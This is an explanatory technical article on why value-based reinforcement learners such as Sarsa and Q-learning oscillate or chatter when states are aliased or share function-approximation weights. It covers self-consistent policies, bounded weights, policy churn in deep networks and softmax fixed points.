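Whichever action the learner mostly takes, the other one has the higher estimate. Raising λ from 0 to 1 widens the gap between the estimates. With these payoffs, the learner cannot settle on either action when ε is below one third, whatever the value of λ.

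Perkins credited Geoffrey Gordon with an earlier counterexample, in a 1996 internal report. *Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes Gordon's task as having a single choice at the start, two intermediate states and a terminal state, with some of the value estimates merged. Gordon showed by argument and simulation that Sarsa with λ = 0 never settles on this task, and wrote that similar examples could be built for other values of λ. That left open the possibility that every task has some value of λ at which the learner settles. Perkins's example rules this out because the learner doesn't settle on it at any value of λ.

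Perkins also noted that the learner switches back and forth between the best and the worst of its deterministic policies.

### The condition the examples share

According to Perkins, a policy can be a stable fixed point only if it is greedy with respect to its own action values. We can check a deterministic policy by working out the estimates the learner would reach if it followed that policy with its usual amount of exploration. The policy is self-consistent if it already takes the action with the highest estimate at every observation. If some other action has a strictly higher estimate, the learner will eventually abandon the policy.

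An ε-greedy learner with a fixed ε therefore oscillates forever if no deterministic policy is self-consistent. Suppose its greedy policy eventually stopped changing. Its behaviour policy would then be fixed, so by the convergence theorem for fixed behaviour, its estimates would converge to the values that this behaviour produces. At those values, some other action has a higher value than the current greedy action, so the greedy policy would have to change, which contradicts the assumption.

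Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* describes the same process as a series of steps towards moving targets. In each episode, Sarsa with λ = 0 moves the estimates towards the current policy's fixed point, which differs from policy to policy.

Gopalan and Thoppe describe this geometrically. The learner's estimates together form one point in a space, which is divided into regions according to which policy is greedy. Within a region, the average update pulls the point towards a fixed location, which they call a landmark. If the landmark is inside its own region, the learner can come to rest there. If it lies in another region, the point crosses a boundary on the way, and a different landmark starts to pull it. The two-state task has one region where Q(A) is higher and one where Q(B) is higher, and each contains the other's landmark.

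The number of self-consistent policies can vary between tasks that look almost the same. In Young and Sutton's oscillating example, a learner that goes right with probability ρ estimates the value of the first state as 3ρ on the left path and 1 + ρ on the right path. The left looks better exactly when the learner goes right more than half the time, so neither always going left nor always going right is self-consistent. If the order of the rewards on both paths is reversed, the right gives +3 and then −1, and the left gives +1 and then −1. The totals are unchanged, but the estimates become −ρ on the left and 3ρ − 1 on the right, so the left looks better only if ρ is below one quarter. Both policies are now self-consistent, and the learner keeps whichever it reaches first, even though going right gives 2 more reward in total.

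Young and Sutton calculated these estimates from exact returns, without bootstrapping or random sampling. Their algorithm is given the environment's dynamics and alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same circularity for a learner that builds a model. Such a learner could follow some policy, record how often one observation leads to another, and work out the best policy for those frequencies, but adopting that policy would change the frequencies.

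A self-consistent policy allows the learner to settle but does not guarantee that it will. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a form of Q-learning three times on a task with two states and two actions, starting from the same estimates each time. The learner stored its estimates in a linear function instead of a table, and this function could represent the optimal values exactly. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a suboptimal policy, and the third ended up switching between two suboptimal policies.

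Whether a policy is self-consistent also depends on how the learner defines the value of an action. Perkins proposed defining it as the expected return from taking the action every time the observation occurs and otherwise following the current policy. In the three-state task, this gives action 0 a value of 0 and action 1 a value of 0.5 whatever the learner currently does, so always taking action 1 is stable. Perkins proved that under this definition, with discounting measured from the start of the episode, the self-consistent policies are exactly the locally optimal ones, which cannot be improved by changing the action at a single observation. At least one such policy always exists if there are finitely many observations and actions. To learn these values, the learner has to repeat an exploratory action every time the observation occurs in an episode, which ordinary Q-learning and Sarsa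 do not do.

### When exploration fades or stops

Learners often explore less as training goes on, and Sarsa can reach the optimal values this way when the state is visible. This gives some reason to hope that the same schedule stops the oscillation when some of the state is hidden.

Reducing ε toward zero does not stop the oscillation, because the contradiction remains. In the loop, as ε approaches zero, a learner that mostly takes action 0 has estimates that approach 4.65 for action 0 and 5.26 for action 1. For a learner that mostly takes action 1, they approach −2.99 and −3.22. In both cases, the action the learner rarely takes has the higher estimate. Perkins proved that Sarsa(λ) keeps switching on the three-state task for every fixed ε below some limit, and noted that the result is not difficult to extend to an ε that shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. The proof relies on the sudden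 jump in ε-greedy behaviour when the ranking changes. Perkins did not know whether a similar example could be built for a smooth rule such as softmax.

A learner that stops exploring altogether no longer updates its estimate for the action it is not taking, so that estimate stays where it was. The self-consistency condition then does not apply, because it requires every estimate to eventually reach the value that the current behaviour would give it.

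Crook traced what happens in the loop. Suppose the learner has mostly taken action 0 with ε = 0.01, and its estimates have almost reached 4.56 for action 0 and 5.17 for action 1. If ε then drops to zero, the learner takes action 1 every time because it has the higher estimate. The estimate for action 1 starts to fall towards −4.21, its true value when taken repeatedly, while the estimate for action 0 stays at 4.56. When the estimate for action 1 drops below 4.56, the learner switches to action 0.

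Action 0 is worth 2.99 when repeated, so its estimate also falls, until it is below the estimate for action 1. The learner switches actions each time the estimates cross, and both estimates keep falling. The estimate for action 0 stops falling at 2.99, but the estimate for action 1 can fall further. The next time the learner takes action 1, its estimate drops below 2.99 and stays there. Action 0 now has the higher estimate, so the learner takes it from then on.

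If exploration ends while the estimates are −2.93 and −3.15, the learner stops switching, because action 0 already has the higher estimate and repeating it raises that estimate to 2.99.

The learner could get stuck on action 1 instead, but only if its estimate for action 0 were below −4.21 when exploration ended. Crook never saw this happen in simulations with γ = 0.9. When γ is below about 0.09, the immediate 0.1 outweighs everything that follows, so repeating action 1 has the higher return and the learner settles on it.

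More generally, a learner that doesn't explore can stay with an action once its frozen estimates for the alternatives are lower than the action's actual return when repeated. After a period of exploration, the learner can therefore settle in the three-state task too, if it changes policy only between episodes. Repeating action 1 earns 0.5 and repeating action 0 earns nothing, so the estimate for action 0 eventually freezes below 0.5. Crook reported that reducing ε to zero and then continuing to learn generally helped learners reach stable policies in larger tasks too, but had no proof that this always works.

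The learner in the two-state task can oscillate forever without exploring. Repeating A and repeating B both return −R/(1 − γ), the lowest return possible in the task. If both estimates start above that level, they stay above it, because every target is above it. While the learner repeats A, the estimate for A falls towards −R/(1 − γ) and eventually drops below the estimate for B, which has not changed. The learner then switches to B, and the same happens to B's estimate. Repeating either action gives no higher return at which its estimate could settle, so the switching continues.

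## What a chattering learner does in the long run

The estimates in the two-state task can never leave a fixed range, however long the learner keeps switching between A and B. The argument for this relied on a table, in which each update changes a single entry. Learners that face too many situations for a table often use a linear function instead, which computes each estimate as a weighted sum of features of the state and action:

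Q(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + … + wₖxₖ(s, a)

Changing one weight changes the estimate for every state and action that has the corresponding feature. An update that corrects one estimate can push another outside the range of possible returns, so the argument for the table doesn't apply here.

### Why the estimates stay bounded

Gordon proved that Sarsa with λ = 0 still cannot diverge when it uses a linear function, provided that it changes its policy only between episodes. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed ε, there are only finitely many ε-greedy policies. During any one episode the learner follows one of them, say π, and the average change in its weights is

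−α A(w − w_π)

Here w_π is the set of weights at which the average update for π is zero. The matrix A also depends on π, because π determines how often the learner visits each state. Sutton showed earlier that A is positive definite, so the average update always points at least partly towards w_π. If the learner followed π forever, its weights would converge to w_π.

The target moves whenever the policy changes, but there are only finitely many targets, so they all lie within a bounded region. The pull towards the current target grows as the weights move away from it, while the distances between the targets stay the same. When the weights are far enough from the region, the average update therefore brings them closer to it, whichever policy is in use. With learning rates that shrink in the usual way, the weights end up inside some sphere and stay there.

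Gordon acknowledged that the sphere is so large that there is little reason to think the estimates inside it are useful. The proof also does not extend to Q-learning, which can diverge with a linear function even if its behaviour policy is fixed. Building on a 2024 result by Meyn, Liu, Xie and Zhang proved a rate at which linear Q-learning approaches a bounded set in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025). Their learner mixes random actions with a softmax whose temperature adapts to the weights, so that it does not become greedier merely because its weights have grown. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other smoothed forms of greedy choice would also work with this kind of scaling.

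For Sarsa, Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, estimated both the size of the region and how fast the weights approach it. They let the policy change at every step, as it does in ordinary Sarsa. In return, they required the action probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights, and they pulled the weights back whenever these left a ball of radius C. Under their conditions, the expected distance between the weights and a particular point w\* is at most

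6√2 L(1 + 4C) / [η(1 − L)] + a term that shrinks to zero

The constant η is positive and depends on the task. L must be below 1 and is proportional to the largest reward times the greatest rate at which the action probabilities can change with the weights. With a suitable learning rate, the last term shrinks about as fast as log t/√t, where t is the number of steps.

The bound is useful only when L is very small. For a large C, its first term is about 34LC/[η(1 − L)]. If η were 1, an L of 0.01 would confine the weights to within about 0.34C of w\* on average. An L of 0.1 would give 3.8C, more than the diameter of the ball, so the bound would not restrict the weights any further. The theorem does not cover ε-greedy learners, because their action probabilities jump. Zhang and colleagues call their bound very coarse and note that it does not concern the quality of the policies.

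They also ran Sarsa on the task that Gordon used in 1996 to demonstrate chattering. The learner chooses between two actions that give no immediate reward. One leads to a state with a reward of −2 and the other to a state with a reward of −1, and the learner has a single estimate for both states. With a nearly greedy softmax, the estimates chattered. Multiplying the rewards by 4 did not make the estimates diverge, and multiplying the rewards by 0.1 stopped the chattering. Each result came from a single run. Smaller rewards produce smaller differences between estimates, so at a fixed temperature they affect softmax choice as a higher temperature would.

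### Grouping states is aliasing under another name

The learner in Gordon's task observes the full state. It confuses the two rewarding states only because its function assigns them the same estimate. As with the bins described earlier, this is equivalent to a POMDP in which the observation is the name of the group. Results about grouped states therefore apply to aliased observations too. Many of these results come from approximate dynamic programming, which computes policies from approximate values, often using a model or a simulator. Researchers in that field call the endless switching "policy oscillation", and Dimitri Bertsekas, a leading figure in the field, drew renewed attention to it around 2010.

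In *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, Wagner calls the POMDP examples "trivially equivalent" to grouping states, and adds an example in which no two states share an estimate outright. The learner passes through three states, choosing left or right in each, and receives a reward only for going left, then right, then left. It computes the middle state's estimates by averaging those of the two outer states.

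A greedy learner goes left in both outer states only if its estimate for left is higher than its estimate for right in each. The average of the outer states' estimates is then also higher for left, so the learner goes left in the middle state too. No greedy policy can collect the reward, but exploration sometimes does, and these successes keep raising the estimates for actions that a greedy policy cannot combine. The learner oscillates even if it uses complete returns. Partial overlap between estimates can therefore have the same effect as full aliasing.

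Wagner distinguishes two reasons why the alternative action keeps looking better. Sometimes the improvement is real but no deterministic policy can achieve it, as in this example and in Perkins's three-state task. In other cases the improvement does not exist. One-step targets treat the observation as if it were a state, so they can combine the start of one path with the reward at the end of another, as happens in Perkins's task with two end states that look the same.

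The alternative's apparent advantage shrinks as the learner takes it more often. A learner that shifted its action probabilities gradually could stop when the advantage reached zero. Wagner proved that, under suitable conditions, a greedy switch is the limit of such a step as its size goes to infinity, and therefore describes oscillation as repeatedly overshooting a stochastic policy.

### What happens at a tie

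Gordon's theorem shows that the weights stay within a region, but not how they move inside it. Researchers usually study a learning algorithm's long-run movement by replacing its small, noisy steps with a differential equation for the average update. This works poorly for an ε-greedy learner because the average update jumps wherever two actions tie.

Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate the difficulty with a single number θ that decreases at rate 1 when it is above zero and increases at rate 1 otherwise. If the steps shrink over time, θ ends up at zero. But the differential equation has no solution that starts at zero, because the rate of change there is 1, which would move θ above zero, where it must decrease. They replace the equation with a differential inclusion, which allows a range of rates where the rate jumps. At zero, θ may change at any rate from −1 to +1, including 0, so it can stay there.

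The same method works for an ε-greedy learner. Within each region where the greedy policy stays the same, the average update is a linear function of the weights. On a boundary between regions, the inclusion allows any weighted average of the updates on the two sides. If both updates point towards the boundary, the weights stay on it and slide along it. The learner's actual weights keep crossing the boundary in small steps, and sliding describes the average of this movement.

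The two-state task shows how this works in numbers. As before, let R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that both estimates have the same value x. If A is slightly ahead, the learner takes it 90% of the time, and the average rewards are again −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. The average changes per step, divided by the learning rate, are

Q(A): 0.9 × (−0.8 + 0.9x − x)

Q(B): 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.9x − x)

If B is slightly ahead, the two changes swap.

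| Value of both estimates | Action slightly ahead | Change in Q(A) | Change in Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −0.72 | +0.08 |
| 0 | B | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| −6.4 | A | −0.144 | +0.144 |
| −6.4 | B | +0.144 | −0.144 |

In every row, the action with the higher estimate loses ground to the other, so the estimates return to a tie. By symmetry, each action is ahead half the time. When both estimates are at zero, each changes by −0.32 on average, so they fall together. At −6.4 the average change is zero and the estimates stop drifting, but the greedy action keeps changing.

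Gopalan and Thoppe's main theorem states that the weights converge to a set that they can stay in forever under the differential inclusion. This set can be a single point inside a region, where the policy settles, or a point on a boundary, where the policy chatters. In principle, it could also be a loop that the weights circle forever. A task may have several such sets.

This explains why the three runs of Q-learning described earlier, which used γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, ended differently. Gopalan and Thoppe found four points at which the average update can be zero. One lies in the region of the optimal policy and another in the region of a suboptimal policy. A third is on the boundary between two other suboptimal policies and attracts the weights from both sides. The fourth is on a different boundary and is unstable, so random variation in the updates eventually carries the weights away from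 it. Chance determines which of the three stable points a run reaches.

The outcome can also depend on the algorithm. On another of their tasks, Sarsa ended at a tie between two policies, while Q-learning, with the same features, settled on a single policy.

Abrupt changes in behaviour when two estimates cross are not enough to cause chattering. A learner with a separate table entry for every state makes them too, but Gopalan and Thoppe showed that the largest error in its table shrinks along every path the differential inclusion allows, including on the boundaries between policies, so Q\* is the only possible limit. When states share weights, reducing the error for the states one policy visits can increase it for the states another policy visits, and there may be no single measure of error that always shrinks.

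The theorem requires learning rates that shrink at the usual pace. For Q-learning, it also applies only to runs in which the weights stay bounded, unless the task meets an extra condition that guarantees this. The most questionable assumption is Gopalan and Thoppe's that each state is drawn independently from the long-run distribution of the current policy or a recent one. This idealises experience replay, in which a learner trains on random samples of stored experience. Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step. In the two-state task, a real learner earns +R every time it switches between actions, including when the switch results from a change in ranking. The idealised model omits the rewards from ranking changes, so a real learner's estimates would not end up at exactly −6.4.

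Zhang and colleagues write that shrinking the learning rate slows the chattering in Gordon's task without stopping it, while Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the estimates converge. Both actions lead to the same merged estimate without any reward along the way, so their values end up exactly equal under any fixed behaviour. If the learner takes the lower-ranked action 10% of the time, then under the conjecture all three estimates could converge to a shared value anywhere between −1.9 and −1.1, which varies from run to run. The greedy policy could still switch forever, because even a tiny change in either action's estimate alters the ranking when the two are tied, so stable estimates are not evidence that the policy has settled.

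### How much chattering costs

In 1999, Sutton listed the behaviour of Sarsa with linear functions among the open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning. He wrote that the weights seemed to "'chatter' in the neighborhood of a good policy" and that this could be completely satisfactory in practice. If the policies on either side of a tie are almost equally good, switching between them loses little reward.

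When two estimates are tied, one policy may still be better than the other, or both may be bad. In the two-state task, mostly taking A and mostly taking B both give an average reward of −0.64 per step, while choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of zero. In the oscillating example from Young and Sutton, the learner alternates between paths worth 2 and 0, so it earns half as much on average as it would by always going right.

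There is also a theoretical reason to prefer a learner that settles. According to Wagner, Bertsekas showed that the bound on how far a policy can fall short of the optimum is much tighter when the sequence of policies converges. But the tighter bound does not guarantee that a learner that converges will reach a better policy than one that doesn't.

Tetris has been the main practical test. With a standard set of features, approximate dynamic programming typically scored around 5,000 points, and one method improved quickly before getting much worse. The cross-entropy method scored between 300,000 and 900,000 points with the same features. Bertsekas suggested that oscillation might contribute to the gap. Wagner tested this and found evidence that numerical instability was the more likely cause, so the low scores are weak evidence that oscillation greatly reduces performance.

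Young and Sutton argue that a learner can do worse than chatter. When the rewards on the left side of their example are swapped, the learner always settles on the worse path. If it goes right with probability ρ, it values the first state on the left at 3ρ and the first state on the right at 3ρ − 1, so the left looks better by 1 for every ρ.

In 30 runs on each example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and ε = 0.05, Q-learning oscillated on the first example and consistently ended up on the worse path in the one with swapped rewards. There it initially tended towards the better path, but its performance dropped suddenly as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

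The same problems can appear in a neural network that receives a different input for every state. Young and Sutton trained deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network, on versions of their tasks in which each state had its own interval on a line. A network with four hidden units learned the better policy in every task. With only two hidden units, the network could not give every state its own value, and the results depended on the task:

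| Example | Result with two hidden units |
|---|---|
| Oscillating | The estimates for the two actions converged to nearly the same value, and the policy kept switching |
| Two stable policies | Many runs first approached the worse policy, but all 30 eventually reached the better one |
| Worse path always looks better | 23 runs settled on values that favoured the worse path, and 7 kept switching |

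In the last example, the seven runs that kept switching took the better path some of the time, so chattering was preferable to settling.

The network with four units shows that extra capacity can remove the problem when the input distinguishes the states. Young and Sutton warn that popular benchmarks may make this fix look easier than it is. An Atari game usually occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play it can take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. Learners in larger environments may not have as much capacity relative to their environment, and no increase in capacity can recover information missing from the input.

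Gopalan and Thoppe give another example, with two states and two actions, in which linear Q-learning always converges to the worst of the four deterministic policies, again without chattering in the limit. They also ran DQN on randomly generated tasks with ten states and ten actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than they started with, and about a fifth ended with a significantly worse one. Each run had a fixed number of updates, so these results don't show where training would eventually have led.

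### Policy churn in deep networks

Deep networks also switch policies for reasons that have little to do with aliasing. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes in two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. Both agents keep an older copy of their network to compute targets. When this copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers gave it and the current network the same batch of stored experience and counted the states in which their greedy actions differed.

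A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in the average state a million times. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

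Agents can play well even when their choice of action keeps changing, because many of the changes don't affect the outcome. In Pong, for example, several sequences of moves may get the paddle to the ball in time. But redundant buttons explain little of the churn, since most changes were not between equivalent actions.

To find the cause of the churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued under altered conditions. In one test, they fixed the policy that generated the data. This breaks the loop behind aliased oscillation, because the occupancy weights can no longer respond to the estimates, but the churn stayed high. It also continued when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they stopped training the deeper parts of the network and trained only a linear function.

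"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" describes policy oscillation as an unlikely explanation for churn, the rapid change in which actions a learner ranks best, since the networks studied should have been large enough to approximate the values well. If limited capacity were the cause, larger networks should churn less, but wider and deeper networks churned more. Larger networks also churned more in Catch, a game small enough for a table, where tabular Q-learning finds the optimal policy. The paper hypothesizes that churn results from two factors combined. An update to a deep network can change the estimates for every state and action, and training updates are noisy. When the best two actions have similar estimates, a small disturbance is enough to reverse their order. In line with this, an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action's estimate and the rest reduced churn substantially.

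Some churn is useful because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, DoubleDQN still learned well with ε set to zero after the first 2% of training. Performance often collapsed if the agent also acted with the older copy of its network, which changed much less frequently. But most of the churn was unnecessary for this purpose, since a network used only for choosing actions provided most of the benefit even when refreshed only once every 1,000 or so updates.

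It may therefore be possible to reduce churn without giving up exploration. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies how changes in values and policy feed into each other, and proposes a simple method that reduced both and improved learning across several algorithms and environments. In 2025, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues applied churn reduction to plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn.

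A greedy policy that keeps changing is therefore not enough to diagnose aliasing. A better test is to freeze the behaviour policy while training continues. If the switching comes from the feedback loop between behaviour and occupancy weights, a tabular learner with shrinking learning rates should settle while its behaviour is fixed and start switching again when it goes back to acting on its own estimates. In a deep network, noisy updates can keep changing the greedy policy whether or not behaviour is frozen.

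## Smoother action choice: a fixed point, but not always a good one

In the two-state task, an ε-greedy learner takes action A with probability either 1 − ε or ε. Whichever action it takes more often, its estimates come to favour the other. Taking A half the time would produce equal estimates, but an ε-greedy learner must rank one action first even when the estimates are tied. Softmax picks both actions equally often when their estimates are equal, and its probabilities change smoothly as the estimates move apart.

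Suppose the learner takes A with probability p. By the same calculation as before, the average reward is (1 − 2p)R for A and (2p − 1)R for B, so the gap Q(A) − Q(B) moves towards 2(1 − 2p)R. Softmax with temperature T takes A with probability p when the gap equals T ln[p/(1 − p)]. At a fixed point, the two must agree:

T ln[p/(1 − p)] = 2(1 − 2p)R

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they are equal only at p = 1/2, whatever the temperature. The average reward per step is −(1 − 2p)²R, so p = 1/2 is also the best choice for a memoryless policy with constant probabilities.

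### Why a smooth rule has a fixed point

Perkins and Pendrith proved that Q-learning and Sarsa have at least one fixed point in a POMDP whenever the action probabilities are a continuous function of the estimates. De Farias and van Roy (2001), in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration*, had proved a similar result for a method that repeatedly recalculates state values and fits a linear function to them. That method may have no fixed point with greedy choice but always has one with softmax.

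This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function that maps a closed box into itself leaves at least one point where it was. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

For Q-learning, let M be the largest possible size of a reward. The tables whose entries all lie between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ) form a box with one dimension per entry. We can take any table in the box and calculate a new one from it:

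1. The action rule turns the estimates into a policy.
2. The policy determines the occupancy weights, and these determine the average rewards and transitions.
3. The right-hand side of the Q-learning equation, with these averages and the old estimates, gives the new estimates.

The new table is still in the box, because a reward of at most M plus a discounted estimate of at most γM/(1 − γ) is at most M/(1 − γ). If the action rule is continuous and the POMDP is ergodic under the policies the rule produces, every step of the calculation is continuous. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, which is a table that the calculation leaves unchanged. The estimates in this table are correct on average under the policy they produce.

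With ε-greedy choice, the first step is not continuous. In the two-state task, if p is just above 1/2, the new p is ε, and if p is just below 1/2, the new p is 1 − ε. The curve of new p against old p therefore jumps across the diagonal, where the two are equal, without touching it.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how many fixed points there are or whether learning will reach one. Crook points out that Perkins and Pendrith's result guarantees neither convergence nor a good policy.

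### When the learner is certain to settle

*A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (Perkins and Precup, 2002) gives a condition that guarantees convergence. In each round, the learner follows one policy while Sarsa fits a linear function to that policy's action values, and it changes the policy only after the weights have converged. The theorem applies to MDPs with linear function approximation, which covers grouped states and therefore aliasing.

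The rule that turns estimates into a policy must give every action at least some fixed probability ε. It must also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant c such that, for any two sets of estimates Q and Q′,

‖policy(Q) − policy(Q′)‖ ≤ c ‖Q − Q′‖

The bars denote Euclidean distance. The constant c limits how sensitive the policy is to the estimates. Perkins and Precup proved that for every suitable task and every ε above zero, there is a positive c small enough that the policies converge to the same limit from any starting point.

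The proof traces the effect of a small change in the policy over one round. The change slightly alters how often each state and action occurs, which slightly alters the weights that Sarsa learns. If two policies are a distance d apart, their estimates differ by at most Kd, where K depends on the task, the features and ε. The next two policies are then at most cKd apart. If cK is below 1, every round brings the policies closer together, so they approach a single limit.

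The two-state task shows what happens when the policy is too sensitive. Let R = 1, and suppose a softmax learner evaluates each policy fully before changing it. The table gives its probability of taking A, starting from 0.6.

| Round | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Each round multiplies a small deviation from 1/2 by −R/T. If T is greater than R, the learner settles. Otherwise, it eventually switches between two nearly deterministic policies, much like an ε-greedy learner. Both columns have a fixed point at 1/2, but the learner reaches it only at the higher temperature.

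Ordinary Q-learning changes its behaviour after every step, before its estimates have moved far. In this task, its average update reduces the gap between the two estimates at any temperature, so it can settle at 1/2 even when T is below R. But lower temperatures require smaller learning rates, so that a single update doesn't change the policy too much.

The theorem is difficult to use in practice because the largest safe value of c depends on the environment's rewards and transitions, which the learner usually does not know. Perkins and Precup suggested starting with a sensitive rule and switching to a less sensitive one whenever successive policies stop getting closer together. They also built an example that fails to converge when c is too large, so some limit on c is necessary.

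A small c also limits how strongly the learner can favour one action over another, even when it correctly finds that the first is much better. Perkins and Precup knew of no guarantee about the quality of the policies such learners reach.

### A fixed point that is worse than oscillating

The four-state loop described earlier shows how poor a fixed point can be. Always taking action 0 is the best policy there, but an ε-greedy learner with little exploration oscillates between the two actions.

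As a softmax learner's temperature approaches zero, the two action estimates at its fixed point approach each other. If they were clearly different, the learner would take the action with the higher estimate almost every time, and that action's estimate would not stay higher. With γ = 0.9, the estimates meet at the crossing point calculated earlier, where the learner takes action 0 about 35% of the time and action 1 about 65%.

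A trip round the loop takes three steps and earns 1 if the learner takes action 0. With action 1, it takes two steps and earns 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The average reward per step is therefore

(0.35 × 1 − 0.65 × 0.9) / (0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 2) = −0.235/2.35 = −0.10

Always taking action 0 earns 1/3, or about +0.33 per step, whereas a nearly greedy softmax learner that reaches its fixed point loses reward.

Higher temperatures help only slightly. Solving the softmax and Q-learning equations together gives one fixed point for each temperature:

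| Temperature | Probability of action 0 | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.50 | +0.02 |

Action 1 has the higher estimate at every positive temperature, so the learner never takes action 0 more than half the time. It performs best when it ignores its estimates and chooses at random.

A learner that never converges can do better than the low-temperature fixed point. A nearly greedy learner that evaluates each policy fully before switching alternates between taking action 0 almost every time, which earns about 0.33 per step, and taking action 1 almost every time, which earns about −0.45. If it spends equal time on each, it averages about −0.06 per step. If it completes the loop equally often with each, it averages (1 − 0.9)/(3 + 2) = +0.02 per step. Both averages are better than the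 fixed point's −0.10, so convergence alone is not a reason to prefer softmax.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, separates two reasons a learner may fall short. The policy-class gap is the difference in performance between the best policy with full information and the best policy the learner can represent. The learning gap is the difference between the best policy the learner can represent and the one it reaches. In the four-state loop, the policy-class gap is zero, so the whole shortfall of 0.43 per step at low temperatures is a learning gap.

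Gözel found a large learning gap in a very different learner, an actor-critic. It adjusts its policy in small steps, using value estimates from a separate component, the critic. The learner must keep a fluctuating quantity v near zero while a second quantity, which it cannot observe, disturbs v. Its control is −kv plus random exploration, so k sets how strongly it reacts to v.

The best value of k is about 1.65, and its cost is only 10.4% higher than that of the ideal controller with memory. But the learner's average update is zero at k = 24.79, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best k. Because the critic has no access to the hidden quantity that keeps v away from zero for long periods, it greatly overestimates the cost of large values of v, and the learner reacts too strongly.

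Gözel started six runs at the best value of k, and all six moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. Gözel does not claim that the runs would eventually reach 24.79, but the runs show that gradual policy changes can lead a learner away from a good policy it already has.

Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* bounds how much reward a policy based on a fixed point can lose when states are grouped. The bounds are lower for fixed points whose weights match how often the resulting policy visits each state, as those of TD(0) do.

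### Softmax and greedy choice in a maze

Crook compared softmax with greedy choice in a maze where the learner sees only the eight squares around it, so several places look the same. The learner receives a penalty of 1 for each move until it reaches the goal. The best deterministic memoryless policy needs 416 moves in total to reach the goal once from each of the 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for a learner that could see its exact position.

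Crook ran Sarsa(λ) 100 times with each of two action rules, for each of two combinations of learning rate and λ. One rule was softmax at a fixed temperature between 0.01 and 0.3. The other was ε-greedy, with ε falling from 0.2 to zero over the first 500,000 steps. The ε-greedy learners then continued learning with greedy choice for another 500,000 steps.

The learners that became greedy found a 416-move policy in 92 runs with one combination and 94 with the other. Softmax found one in at most 45 runs out of 100 at any temperature. Temperatures around 0.03 worked best, and at 0.01 no run produced a policy that reached the goal from every starting square. When Crook added a reward of 10 at the goal, a wider range of temperatures worked, which suggests that the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards.

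These results don't isolate the effect of smooth choice, because the other group also stopped exploring. As in the four-state loop, a learner that stops exploring can settle because it no longer updates the estimates for the actions it avoids. Crook also tested every policy by always taking the action with the highest estimate, although the softmax learners had never behaved that way in training.

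At a temperature of 0.3, this difference mattered in 49 of the 200 runs. In those runs, the learner ended with a policy that no single change of action could improve, but a learner following it from one corner would move back and forth between two squares forever. During training, a random move would eventually have freed the learner from this loop, so the policy could remain stable. Crook suggested training a learner under the same conditions in which it will be used.

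Greedy choice lost its advantage when the learner could also choose to look further in one direction before moving, and softmax did about as well or slightly better. With one-step Q-learning and Sarsa, greedy choice worked over a wider range of learning rates, but softmax settled faster when it did settle. Only three of the 3,360 policies from the one-step algorithms were clearly impossible to improve by changing a single action. Crook did not recommend either rule in general.

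### What regularised Q-learning converges to

Softmax can also be used in the update target instead of in the rule that generates behaviour. Sinha and colleagues studied this in 2025 for learners whose table has an entry for each pair of agent state and action. An agent state is any summary of past observations and actions that the learner updates at every step, even just the latest observation.

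Their learner subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, and the penalty depends on the policy's action probabilities. The most common choice, entropy regularisation, favours policies that spread their choices over several actions. Another choice penalises differences from a reference policy. With entropy regularisation, the maximum in the Q-learning target becomes a soft maximum:

(1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(z′, b))

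Here z′ is the next agent state, the sum runs over the actions b, and β controls the strength of the regularisation. If the two estimates are 1 and 0, the soft maximum is 1.31 for β = 1 and almost exactly 1 for β = 10. The learner derives its policy from its table using a softmax with temperature 1/β.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the table converges with probability 1 to the solution of a regularised version of the averaged MDP. They assumed the usual learning rates and a fixed behaviour policy under which the whole process approaches a long-run distribution and every entry keeps being updated. In a test with four states and two observations, the estimates from 25 runs of 100,000 steps approached the predicted values.

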